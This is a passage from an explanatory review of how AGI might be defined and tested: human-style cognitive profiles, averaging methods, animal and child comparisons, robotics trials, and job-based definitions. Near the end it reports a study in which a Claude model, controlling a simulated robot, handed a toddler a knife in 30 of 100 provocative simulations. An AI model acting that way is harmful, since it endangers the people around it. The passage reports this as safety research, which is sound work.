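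The largest remaining gap was in storing new memories, where neither model earned a point. A typical task is to recall a grocery list or the plot of a film from an earlier session. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models' condition to amnesia, because they have to learn the context again in every conversation. Developers partly make up for this with long context windows, which let a model take in a lot of text at once, and with search tools that reduce invented facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think a long context hides the weakness instead of removing it, because it is expensive and does not scale to tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

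These results are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website in August 2026, but newer models have since done well on tasks related to GPT-5's zeros. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires models to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, an ability close to the adaptation that GPT-5 lacked. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the harness used for that score let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. Anyone retesting a current model would have to decide whether such notes count as long-term memory.

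### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues offer a different list in their March 2026 framework. They draw on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as intelligence tests. Eight of their ten faculties are basic building blocks:

- Perception is taking in and processing information from the senses, including text.
- Generation is producing outputs such as speech, text, movements and computer commands.
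- Attention is focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- Learning is acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory is storing information and retrieving it later.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition is knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions are the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal, such as planning, suppressing an impulse and switching strategy.

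The remaining two abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. For instance, a person who comforts a grieving colleague has to perceive an expression, remember what happened and hold back a tactless remark.

This list has separate entries for attention, metacognition and social cognition, which Hendrycks and colleagues either spread across other domains or barely cover. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because response times depend partly on hardware and network connections, although they still want testers to record speed throughout. They also leave out creativity because judges often disagree about whether a new idea is good.

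Their evaluation protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out and independently audited, and they should vary in difficulty and format because a quirk of one format can inflate or depress a score. Testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because many of the abilities people use in real situations mature only in adulthood and after formal schooling. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

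Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on even one of the ten faculties to struggle in some real situations. One that beats the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost anyone in the sample on everything tested, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

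Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is harder than being average overall. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one in 11 would. A system could therefore fail this standard even if its abilities were more even than most people's.

The paper's example profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say they do not yet know how much each faculty matters in practice. They have theoretical reasons to expect that a system that cannot plan will fail at long tasks, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such links.

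### Tests built for the framework

Burnell and colleagues found few good tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so in March 2026 they launched a competition with the data-science platform Kaggle, offering $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties.

One winner in the executive functions track was Turn Bench, a set of simple games in which the rules or goals change partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by its co-creator zxsimon, describes the games. In the farm games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. When the goal changes, the farm may no longer be worth finishing. Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could not complete in time, called this a "critical mistake" and kept building.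 In the battle games, the player must discover which creatures are strong against which opponents. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, then wasted about ten turns confirming that the alternatives were worse. By then the strengths had reversed, and it did not explore again.

These failures resemble poor executive function in a person. But the human comparison used only five testers, who found the battle games trivial, whereas Burnell and colleagues want a large, representative sample. zxsimon also concedes that Turn Bench does not closely match real uses of AI and that its results might not hold if the instructions were reworded.

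*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers several of the neglected faculties with tasks from cognitive science. It has 60 items on attention and 88 on executive functions, which test switching between tasks, resisting a misleading response and handling different formats. Every item also checks how well the model monitors its own performance, so testers can see whether a model that detects its errors on one kind of problem also detects them on another. During the Kaggle competition, the battery's designers also developed a task that tests how a model regulates its choices when the payoffs are explicit.

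In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a test of whether a model answers simple questions correctly every time, not just once. It has 544 everyday prompts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Repeated attempts matter because a model's answers vary between runs. A model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly will usually pass a single attempt, but it has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten of ten independent attempts right.

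### What an average can hide

A profile of ten scores is awkward to compare or put in a headline, so people are strongly tempted to average them. If a system scores 90% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage, its arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 81%, which sounds close to human level. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero.

The choice depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it often cannot, because abilities depend on each other and the weakest can limit the whole system. Instead of choosing one kind of average, Fourati uses a family of them with an adjustable exponent, p:

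M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The scores in the n domains are s₁ to sₙ. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. For very large negative values of p, only the lowest score matters. Fourati's overall measure, here called the coherence score, is the average value of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1, which corresponds to the area under the curve of M(p).

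The next table applies these formulas to the example above and to a system that is identical except for a score of 30% in its weakest domain.

| Measure | Nine domains at 90%, one at 0% | Nine domains at 90%, one at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 81% | 84% |
| p = 0.5 | 73% | 83% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 81% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 75% |
| Coherence score | about 32% | about 80% |

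Fourati applied the measure to the domain scores of Hendrycks and colleagues, using a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%. The coherence score was 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still scored well above GPT-4, but its coherence score was much further from 100% than its total score.

The exact figures depend on how the calculation treats zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. The true value is zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Replacing zeros with a trillionth of full marks would have given about 4%, and with a hundredth about 39%. The coherence score is less sensitive, and falls only to about 22% if zeros are left as zeros.

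Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5 Pro's score of 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to agree. The 17 benchmark results that Fourati reproduces for GPT-5.1 range from 1% to 94%, so almost any total would be close to one of them.

A more serious problem is deciding which abilities are essential. A deaf adult with full marks in the other nine domains would have a geometric mean of zero and a coherence score of about 36%, though this person clearly has general intelligence. The ordinary average of 90% is much more sensible. For a system that can't form new memories, a lower score seems more reasonable, because the weakness affects nearly everything it might do over several days. Burnell and colleagues also note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.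 A single formula can score both cases correctly only if someone first decides which domains can compensate for which.

Domain scores can also hide zeros. GPT-5 gets six points for auditory processing, with full marks for recognising speech, two points out of three for its voice and none for speech sounds, rhythm or music. If graders took geometric means within the domains too, GPT-5 would score zero in seven of the ten. A profile is therefore more informative than any total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting one, but it still doesn't show differences within its categories.

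### Whether human groupings hold in machines

The categories may also be wrong for machines. Factor analysis finds skills that go together in people, who all have similar brains. AI systems are built differently and learn differently, so they may have some of these skills without the others. This matters because a test can sample only a few tasks for each ability. When someone does well on two tests of working memory, a psychologist can expect a good result on a third, because people's scores on such tests correlate. Without a similar correlation among machines, two good results would be much weaker evidence about the third.

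Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, looked for such correlations in 54 models from 23 families, whose parameters anyone can download. They gave the models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. If these groups reflected real abilities of the models, a model's scores on some tasks in a group should help predict its score on another task in that group.

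The psychological groups hardly improved predictions of models' scores. Hou and colleagues left out one model family at a time and predicted its scores from patterns in the rest. Their baseline predicted a model's score on each task from its general performance on the other 12, which rose with model size. Adding the model's scores on tasks from the same group reduced the error by only 3%, with a 95% interval from a 6% reduction to a 6% increase. They then tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the psychological groups.

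Hou and colleagues also checked that their method could have detected groups as strong as those in people. In 97 of 100 simulations with groups of that strength, the correct grouping ranked among the best 5%. Some pairs of tasks did have different correlations in people and models. Repeating digits and spotting a letter that appeared two or three steps earlier are both supposed to measure working memory. Their scores had a correlation of 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. In a different sample of people, repeating digits had almost no correlation (0.06) with the Stroop task, which involves naming a colour while ignoring a conflicting word, compared with 0.44 in the models.

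This is good evidence against assuming that abilities group together in machines as they do in humans, but it doesn't settle the question. A direct comparison with 345 people on five of the tasks was inconclusive. The digits and letters also stayed visible to the models throughout, so the "memory" tasks required little memory, which makes it less surprising that the scores did not group together. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, which include the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

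Their results on confidence show another way a human test can go wrong. Testers can ask a model how sure it is, but zxsimon doubts that the stated number means much and would prefer to infer confidence from bets. Hou and colleagues tried both. If one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, people give the right one higher confidence about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for the models' stated confidence was 57%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The bets were no better, because 37 of the 54 models always chose the same stake. One of them, Gemma3 27B, answered 87% of the questions correctly but always bet low. When Hou and colleagues changed the labels on the bets, most models kept choosing the same letter regardless of the amount, so the bets largely measured a preference for a label.

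Yet the probabilities that many of the models assigned to possible answers were a useful guide to their accuracy. In 41 models that allowed the comparison, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 76% of the time. A tester who relied on stated confidence or bets would have missed this.

Burnell and colleagues partly answer the worry that machines don't work like people by classifying what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. For example, they would measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They do not require separate short-term and long-term memory, because that division describes mechanisms in the human brain.

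This is a good answer if the claim is only that a system performs certain tasks as well as people do, since that can be true however the system works. It does not justify calling the result "attention" and expecting the system to succeed on attention tasks that nobody has tried. Testers would need either evidence that machines that do well on some attention tasks tend to do well on others, or a much wider sample of those tasks. Burnell and colleagues require several tasks in different formats, which helps, but testing machines may take more tasks per faculty than testing people.

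The objection is harder for Hendrycks and colleagues to answer because they want to know whether a system has the underlying human abilities, and they distrust strategies that compensate for missing ones. Burnell and colleagues test the whole system with its tools, so a built-in notebook could raise its memory score, while Hendrycks and colleagues might still diagnose amnesia. But Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory.

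## The view that machines should first match animals and young children

The tests favoured by Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues mostly require the subject to follow instructions. Dogs and toddlers often cannot do this, but they will look for food that has gone out of sight. Some researchers think machines should match abilities like this before anyone compares them with educated adults.

### Why start with animals and infants

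Animal tests need no language, since the subject only sees a scene and acts. A language model may answer a written question about hidden food correctly because it has read many similar sentences, or because the wording gives away what the tester is looking for. Some of what toddlers can see, such as the exact curve of a line, is also hard to put into words. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a benchmark of such visual tasks. In one version, image generators had to draw their answers to 280 questions. Nano Banana Pro scored 18.3% and GPT-Image-1.5 scored 9.8%; both models are from late 2025.

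Animal abilities also seem to underlie later ones, such as language. *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that people learn about cause and effect by handling objects, and that this experience gives words some of their meaning. A child fills cups and knocks over towers long before it can explain "full" or "unstable". A machine that learned those words only from text might use them fluently but still misjudge how full a real cup is. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) similarly argues that fluent language is not enough for intelligence, even though ChatGPT can write a sonnet on demand, a task Turing proposed in 1950.

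Psychologists have also spent a century learning to rule out ways of passing a test without the ability it is meant to measure. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) gives three principles for designing an animal experiment. The task should rely only on basic functions that the animal already has, such as moving and wanting food. It should also require the ability under study. Finally, experimenters should remove or control for anything else that could help, such as a smell that leads a rat to the food in a maze. By contrast, AI developers at the time often trained a program on a game and tested it on the same game or a slight variation, so a high score did not show which abilities the program had.

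The roboticist Hans Moravec gave another reason, which is that what is easy for animals has been hard for machines. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. He thought this was because evolution had worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000, and that reasoning feels harder to people only because it evolved more recently. If Moravec was right, tests of adult reasoning make machines look closer to general intelligence than they are.

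### The Animal-AI Environment and its hidden-food tests

Beyret and colleagues built a virtual laboratory in which AI systems can take tests designed for animals. The system controls a ball-shaped body that can turn and move forwards or backwards in a fenced arena 40 body-widths across. Green and yellow balls serve as food and earn points, while touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the attempt. The system loses points over time, which gives it a reason to hurry, much as hunger does for a laboratory animal. Experimenters build the tasks from walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks.

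The accompanying testbed has ten levels of 30 tasks each, from fetching food in an open arena to using blocks as tools. Each task has three variants that differ in details such as the starting position or the size of the food, which makes 900 variants in all.

Several tasks involve food that goes out of sight. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) describes an example from its own version of the arena, in which the subject has four legs. Food rolls behind a wall. A barrier divides the space behind the wall in two, with the food on one side and a hole in the ground on the other. The subject has to go round the correct end of the wall to reach food it can no longer see.

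Success suggests object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Several simpler explanations are also possible, but testers have a way to rule out each one.

| Simpler explanation | How testers can rule it out |
|---|---|
| The subject found the food by luck | Compare its success rate with that of an agent that acts at random |
| It always turns to the same side | Change the side on which the food disappears |
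| It was already heading for the food and kept going | Hold it still until the food is out of sight |
| It has learned to approach a particular colour | Recolour the walls and floor |
| It only reacts to what it sees at each moment | Black out its view for part of the task |

The testbed spreads these controls across its levels. One level recolours tasks from earlier levels, for example, and another makes the view go dark at intervals. The early levels use visible food because a subject that can't get round a wall will fail a hidden-food task even if it knows where the food is.

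A subject that passed every control might still not picture the food behind the wall. It could be following a rule such as "go to where the food disappeared". One way to tell the two apart is to hide the food in a cup and then move the cup, so that the food is no longer where it disappeared. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also titled *The Animal-AI Environment*, note that psychologists still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects.

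### AI agents against children

In 2019, developers entered 61 AI agents in the Animal-AI Olympics. The developers knew which objects the arena could contain, but the organisers kept the tasks secret. Most of the agents used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The developers of the winner, Trrrrr, also rewarded it for moving upwards, so that it would look for ramps. In one task where food dropped into a hole, it circled on a ramp instead of searching for the food.

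In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) turned 40 of the tasks into an online game for children aged six to ten. Fifty-nine children finished it. The analysis covered the 52 children and 30 agents that passed at least two of the four easiest tasks. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents 34%.

The next table shows how often an agent would outscore a child if a tester picked one of each at random. Ties count as half a win, so 50% would mean agents and children did equally well.

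| Level | What the tasks involve | Agent outscores child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetching food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2 | Choosing the better reward | 43% |
| 3 | Getting round obstacles | 3% |
| 4 | Avoiding dangerous areas | 17% |
| 5 | Working out where food must be | 13% |
| 6 | Earlier tasks with new colours and shapes | 10% |
| 7 | Earlier tasks with the view going dark | 19% |
| 8 | Remembering hidden food | 5% |
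| 9 | Comparing quantities | 14% |
| 10 | Using objects as tools | 25% |

The differences on the first two levels were not statistically significant. The agents could go to food in plain view almost as well as the children, but they did much worse when something was in the way. When food was behind a transparent barrier, the two best agents kept driving into the barrier instead of going round it.

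The controls also showed that the agents relied on shortcuts. Changing only the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling sharply changed their scores on a simple navigation task. Trrrrr solved one detour task but failed a nearly identical one that changed where it and the food started. A subject that understood how to get round an obstacle would have solved both.

The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, each did better overall than about 22% of the children, but their scores varied widely between kinds of task. In the open arena ironbar was at the children's 97th percentile, but on the recoloured tasks it was at the 1st. It passed a task that rewarded waiting for better food but failed a similar one in which the view went dark. Trrrrr did the reverse, so neither seems to have had a general ability to wait.

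The children's scores also reflected more than their understanding. The children played at home without a researcher present and had twice as long as the agents for each task. Their age made little difference, but those who often played joystick games tended to do better.

A more advanced learning method did not close the gap. In their 2023 paper, Voudouris and colleagues tested Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and had achieved leading results in Minecraft. They trained it on one variant of each of the 300 tasks and tested it on all 900 variants, so it had already practised on a third of the test. It would still have come only 25th out of 64 in the Olympics. More training might have helped, since Dreamer-v3 trained for 25 million steps and Trrrrr for 70 million.

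A hand-written program that followed fixed rules, such as heading for any food it detected, would have come 27th. It had no rules about hidden objects or tools, so an agent could evidently get a middling total without the abilities that the harder levels were meant to measure. The scores on separate levels are much more informative than the total.

### Language models in the same arena

In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues gave the same 40 tasks to three language models that could also process images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At each turn, a model received a picture of the arena and replied with its reasoning and a few commands, such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward 10 units". Software carried out the commands and sent back a new picture. Each model attempted every task three times, which gave 12 attempts per level. Mecattaf and colleagues compared the results with those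 of all 59 children and the top ten agents from the Olympics.

The models passed some tasks on the first two levels, but only a few on the rest. They never did better than the Olympics agents and did much worse than the children. The testers tried adding a worked example with pictures on the first three levels only, and it made no clear difference overall. GPT-4o did improve with it on the obstacle tasks, where it matched the better Olympics agents and the weaker children.

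These results probably underestimate the models' understanding. A model received no visual input while the harness carried out its commands, so it could turn all the way around without detecting food beside it. Models often lined up almost correctly with the food, rolled past it and had to turn back. They could send at most 30 sets of commands per task, and they started each task afresh, whereas the children could learn from one task to the next.

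The low scores therefore combine the effects of poor understanding and clumsy controls. The problem is worst on the hardest levels, where the models passed almost nothing. A model that cannot reliably steer to visible food does not meet the first of Beyret and colleagues' principles, so its failure to find hidden food is weak evidence about object permanence. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, so it is a poor guide to what AI could do in the arena by late 2026.

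### When a test suits one species better than another

Researchers have made similar mistakes with animals. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early studies in which researchers concluded that dogs lacked object permanence. An experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later research showed that the container distracted them and they were tracking it instead of the reward. Studies with other methods now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

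Tests can underestimate language models in the same way. Models read text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 may be a single token, but a long number can break into awkward pieces. Models used to do badly at sums with large numbers, but they do much better when testers reduce this splitting problem, so their errors did not necessarily mean that they failed to understand arithmetic.

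Tests can also overstate ability. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the 1900s for seeming to do arithmetic, was responding to cues his owner gave unknowingly. Similarly, image classifiers can recognise objects more accurately than people, yet fail when someone alters a picture in ways no person would notice. They often rely on surface features such as texture, so their high scores do not show that they recognise objects as people do.

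Both kinds of error affect the comparisons with children. In laboratories, human infants can pull a string to get an object at about 42 weeks old. Yet the six- to ten-year-olds in the 2022 comparison did poorly on the virtual version, and so did the agents. In that version, the hook was too big to see all at once, and the players could push things but not pull them. The children's poor results don't show that they lack an ability babies have, so an AI agent's failure on these tasks is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

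The two best agents also beat the average child on some tasks in which the view went dark, but this isn't clear evidence that they remembered their surroundings better. The agents received their own speed as numbers, whereas the children had to read it from a display while playing against the clock.

The comparisons also provide little evidence about how agents compare with animals, since no animals were tested. An agent that scores below schoolchildren might score above or below a dog. Voudouris and colleagues hope to give animals the same tasks using a joystick, a touchscreen or a physical copy of the arena.

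### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Most of the newer evidence comes from language models that control robots. In a trial in November 2025, GPT-5.1 steered a robot towards a toy penguin. According to *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026), the robot overshot and the toy left its field of view, but the model correctly inferred that the toy was now "off to our left". When the toy later disappeared again, the model inferred that it was to the left or slightly behind. The model then detected a second penguin to the right and steered the robot towards that one instead, although both penguins had been visible in an earlier picture.

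The model had a rough form of object permanence, since it kept reasoning about something it could not see, but it failed to keep track of which penguin was which. This is only one run, without the controls an animal psychologist would want, but it shows why testers should record how a subject behaves as well as whether it succeeds. A careless version of the test would have passed a robot that reached any penguin, even the wrong one.

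In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a model's skill with robots depended heavily on the control method. Models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, a separate program that had already learned to move the robot.

GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September, was much better with robots than many people expected. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was remarkably good. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra also beat the best specialised robot models at handling objects.

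The same month, *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used Astra to guide a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot tidied up and, when a person asked for some medicine, fetched it from a place that was out of view. This resembles a hidden-food task, but the harness stored pictures of places the robot had visited and provided ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The result shows that the whole system can find a hidden object, but not that Astra could do so without the stored pictures.

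Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test. In November, the company had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

The new scenes control for memorised movements, much as the recoloured tasks do in the Animal-AI testbed. The models get very little practice compared with Dreamer-v3's 25 million steps, but they start with far more knowledge from earlier training.

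How a robot acquires a skill also matters. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday challenges admits that he badly underestimated robots, which beat the test within months. He had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but robots learned them from video alone. Developers typically train a model on recordings of a person steering the robot through a task hundreds of times. By Chollet's standard, this much practice makes the skill weaker evidence of intelligence, and a robot that can spread peanut butter may still need hundreds more demonstrations to learn to fold a shirt.

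### Whether animal skills have to come first

The view is false if it means that machines must master animal skills before they can do advanced reasoning. In 2025, language models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad, and in the same year GPT-5.1 confused two toy penguins. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while models still mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves. Machines did not have to follow the order of evolution and childhood, in which physical skills came before mathematics.

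Defenders of the animal-first view can reply that a theorem prover is not an AGI, and that a general system would need animal skills as well. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim from what machines should learn first to what AGI includes. Even under a definition that leaves out physical skills, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system would still need some of the abilities tested in the Animal-AI testbed. Keeping track of hidden food, for example, takes memory and spatial reasoning, and the children in the 2022 comparison did it with arrow keys.

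Astra's success with robots suggests that physical skills can also come after abstract ones. Its developers did not build it specifically for robots. Williams describes people trying it on them because it had become much better at spatial reasoning, as shown by its computer designs for objects such as a car transmission. Better general abilities may bring some animal-like skills. But many of these robots still depend on separately trained controllers for balance and movement, which are among the abilities that Moravec thought had evolved over the longest time.

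A weaker version of the animal-first view has better support. On this version, a machine that does not understand its surroundings well may fail to apply what it knows, even when it can explain the right action in words. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in December 2026 on six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then in control of a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written scenarios. When they controlled the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were meant to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a real home. But the results show that a model's good answers about a situation are weak evidence that it will recognise that situation when it is in one.

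Animal tests might help explain such errors. Testers could put current models in the Animal-AI arena with finer controls and new, secret tasks, after checking that each model can reach visible food. They could then see whether the models that best track hidden objects also make the fewest dangerous mistakes with a robot. If so, the tests would help predict behaviour in the physical world, whether or not animal-level skill is a step towards AGI.

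## The view that tests should measure useful work instead of general intelligence

Some people would test useful work directly. A hospital that wants software to write discharge letters needs to know how good the letters are, and scores for finding hidden food or repeating digits are little help with that. Some who hold this view keep AGI as the goal and define it by the jobs a machine can do. Others give up the goal and evaluate each application separately, so a system that writes excellent discharge letters gets no credit for anything else.

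### Defining AGI by the jobs a machine can do

In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which measures the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. According to the Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, he meant it to replace the Turing test. The sample jobs listed in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) include roofer's helper, paralegal and marriage counsellor, so a machine would need a body to get a full score.

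Nilsson asked only whether machines are capable of doing the jobs, not whether anyone has automated them, because he thought many of the jobs would probably disappear, "just as manufacturing buggy whips did". MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests in *What is AGI?* (2013) that testers could check this by listing the economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. Probably no human could pass them all, but MIRI thinks that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI could train itself much faster.

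A company could also pass by building a separate program for every job on the list, even if none of them could learn a new job. MIRI gives the example of a self-driving car, which a researcher in the 1960s might have taken as a sign of AGI, but which Google built partly by mapping almost every road in advance. The employment test is therefore a better measure of how much work machines could take over than of how general any one machine is.

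OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a stricter standard of quality than Nilsson, who asked only for acceptable work. It requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to the number of jobs or to their value. If an AI outperformed people at 80 out of 100 jobs, but the other 20 produced 60% of the economy's value, it would meet the definition by number of jobs but not by value.

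These details matter because OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can estimate without deciding what counts as success.

OpenAI has also reportedly used a very different definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under this agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very profitable advertising program could therefore count as AGI, but a system that did every job in the economy for free would not. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*,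 argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the financial interests of the companies trying to build it.

OpenAI has since put less emphasis on the term. *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Altman (2026), mentions AGI only twice and does not define it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes this as a shift of attention from the future towards the present.

### Why AGI might not be a milestone

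The best-known case for giving up the goal is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but gradually and under human control. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and people's decisions to use those products.

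A month later, in *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor applied this view to AGI by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion is unmistakable and has immediate effects. They argue that neither would be true of AGI.

They first argue that economic effects lag behind ability. Electricity, computers and the internet each took decades to spread because companies had to develop useful products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to adapt the law. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives translation as an extreme case. AI translation was close to human quality almost ten years ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

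Narayanan also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need, testing the product and taking responsibility for it. If AI made the coding ten times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 100-hour project would still take about 70 hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor next separate capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the surrounding world. They think Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, mixes the two when he describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, order materials and direct experiments. A capable system could prove theorems by itself, but it could order materials only if someone gave it an account and a budget. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no level of capability makes human control impossible. They expect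 business incentives to favour human oversight, with regulation where those incentives are too weak.

Their last step is to sort definitions of AGI into three kinds, each with a different fault.

| What the definition is based on | Example | Fault, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on the world | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Nobody can apply it until AI has spread through the economy |
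| Internal workings | Understanding cause and effect as people do | Testers can't observe it directly, and large economic effects may come long before it |
| Behaviour on tests | Passing exams in mathematics, physics and computer science | Developers can build systems that beat the tests without being useful |

For the last kind, *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of the American bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10%, but the exam puts too much weight on legal knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test on a computer. MIRI's plan to use vocational exams has the same problem. These exams were good enough for people partly because employers could assume that anyone who passed could also keep an appointment and notice an upset client.

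Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that no definition can identify AGI both early and with certainty. But test scores give an early, uncertain estimate of what a system will do, and its later effects show how accurate the tests were. A score can therefore be useful even if it doesn't mark a milestone.

### Why they call a laboratory test a category error

Narayanan and Kapoor say it would be "absurd" to test a system alone in a laboratory to find out whether it outperforms people at their jobs. They call this a category error, because the answer depends on the world as well as the system. Similarly, a chemist can measure how much silver a coin contains but can't find out in the laboratory whether shops will accept it.

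Their example is a medical researcher, whose job includes running large experiments on people. Society should not and will not let AI run those experiments on its own, so an AI system can't do the whole job, however capable it is. They think similar obstacles exist in almost every occupation.

This argument combines whether AI is allowed to do a job with whether it can. A ban on AI-run medical trials would keep AI out of the job without showing how well it could have run them. Nilsson avoided this problem by asking only whether AI is capable of doing a job. His version is better for measuring what AI can do, although a ban matters as much as ability when forecasting unemployment.

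Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that real work is too messy to copy in a laboratory, and that nobody will know whether AI could automate it, even in theory, until AI is in use everywhere. This is a good reason to distrust laboratory results, but it doesn't make them meaningless. Employers learn something from interviews and more from a trial period, and testers can likewise learn more about AI by moving from simulations to real workplaces. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and shop in which AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. A few such trials can't settle whether AI outperforms people at most work, but they can provide evidence before AI has spread through the economy.

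### Six traps for researchers

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly address businesses and governments. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues address AI researchers, and argue that the pursuit of AGI makes it harder to choose good research goals. They identify six traps:

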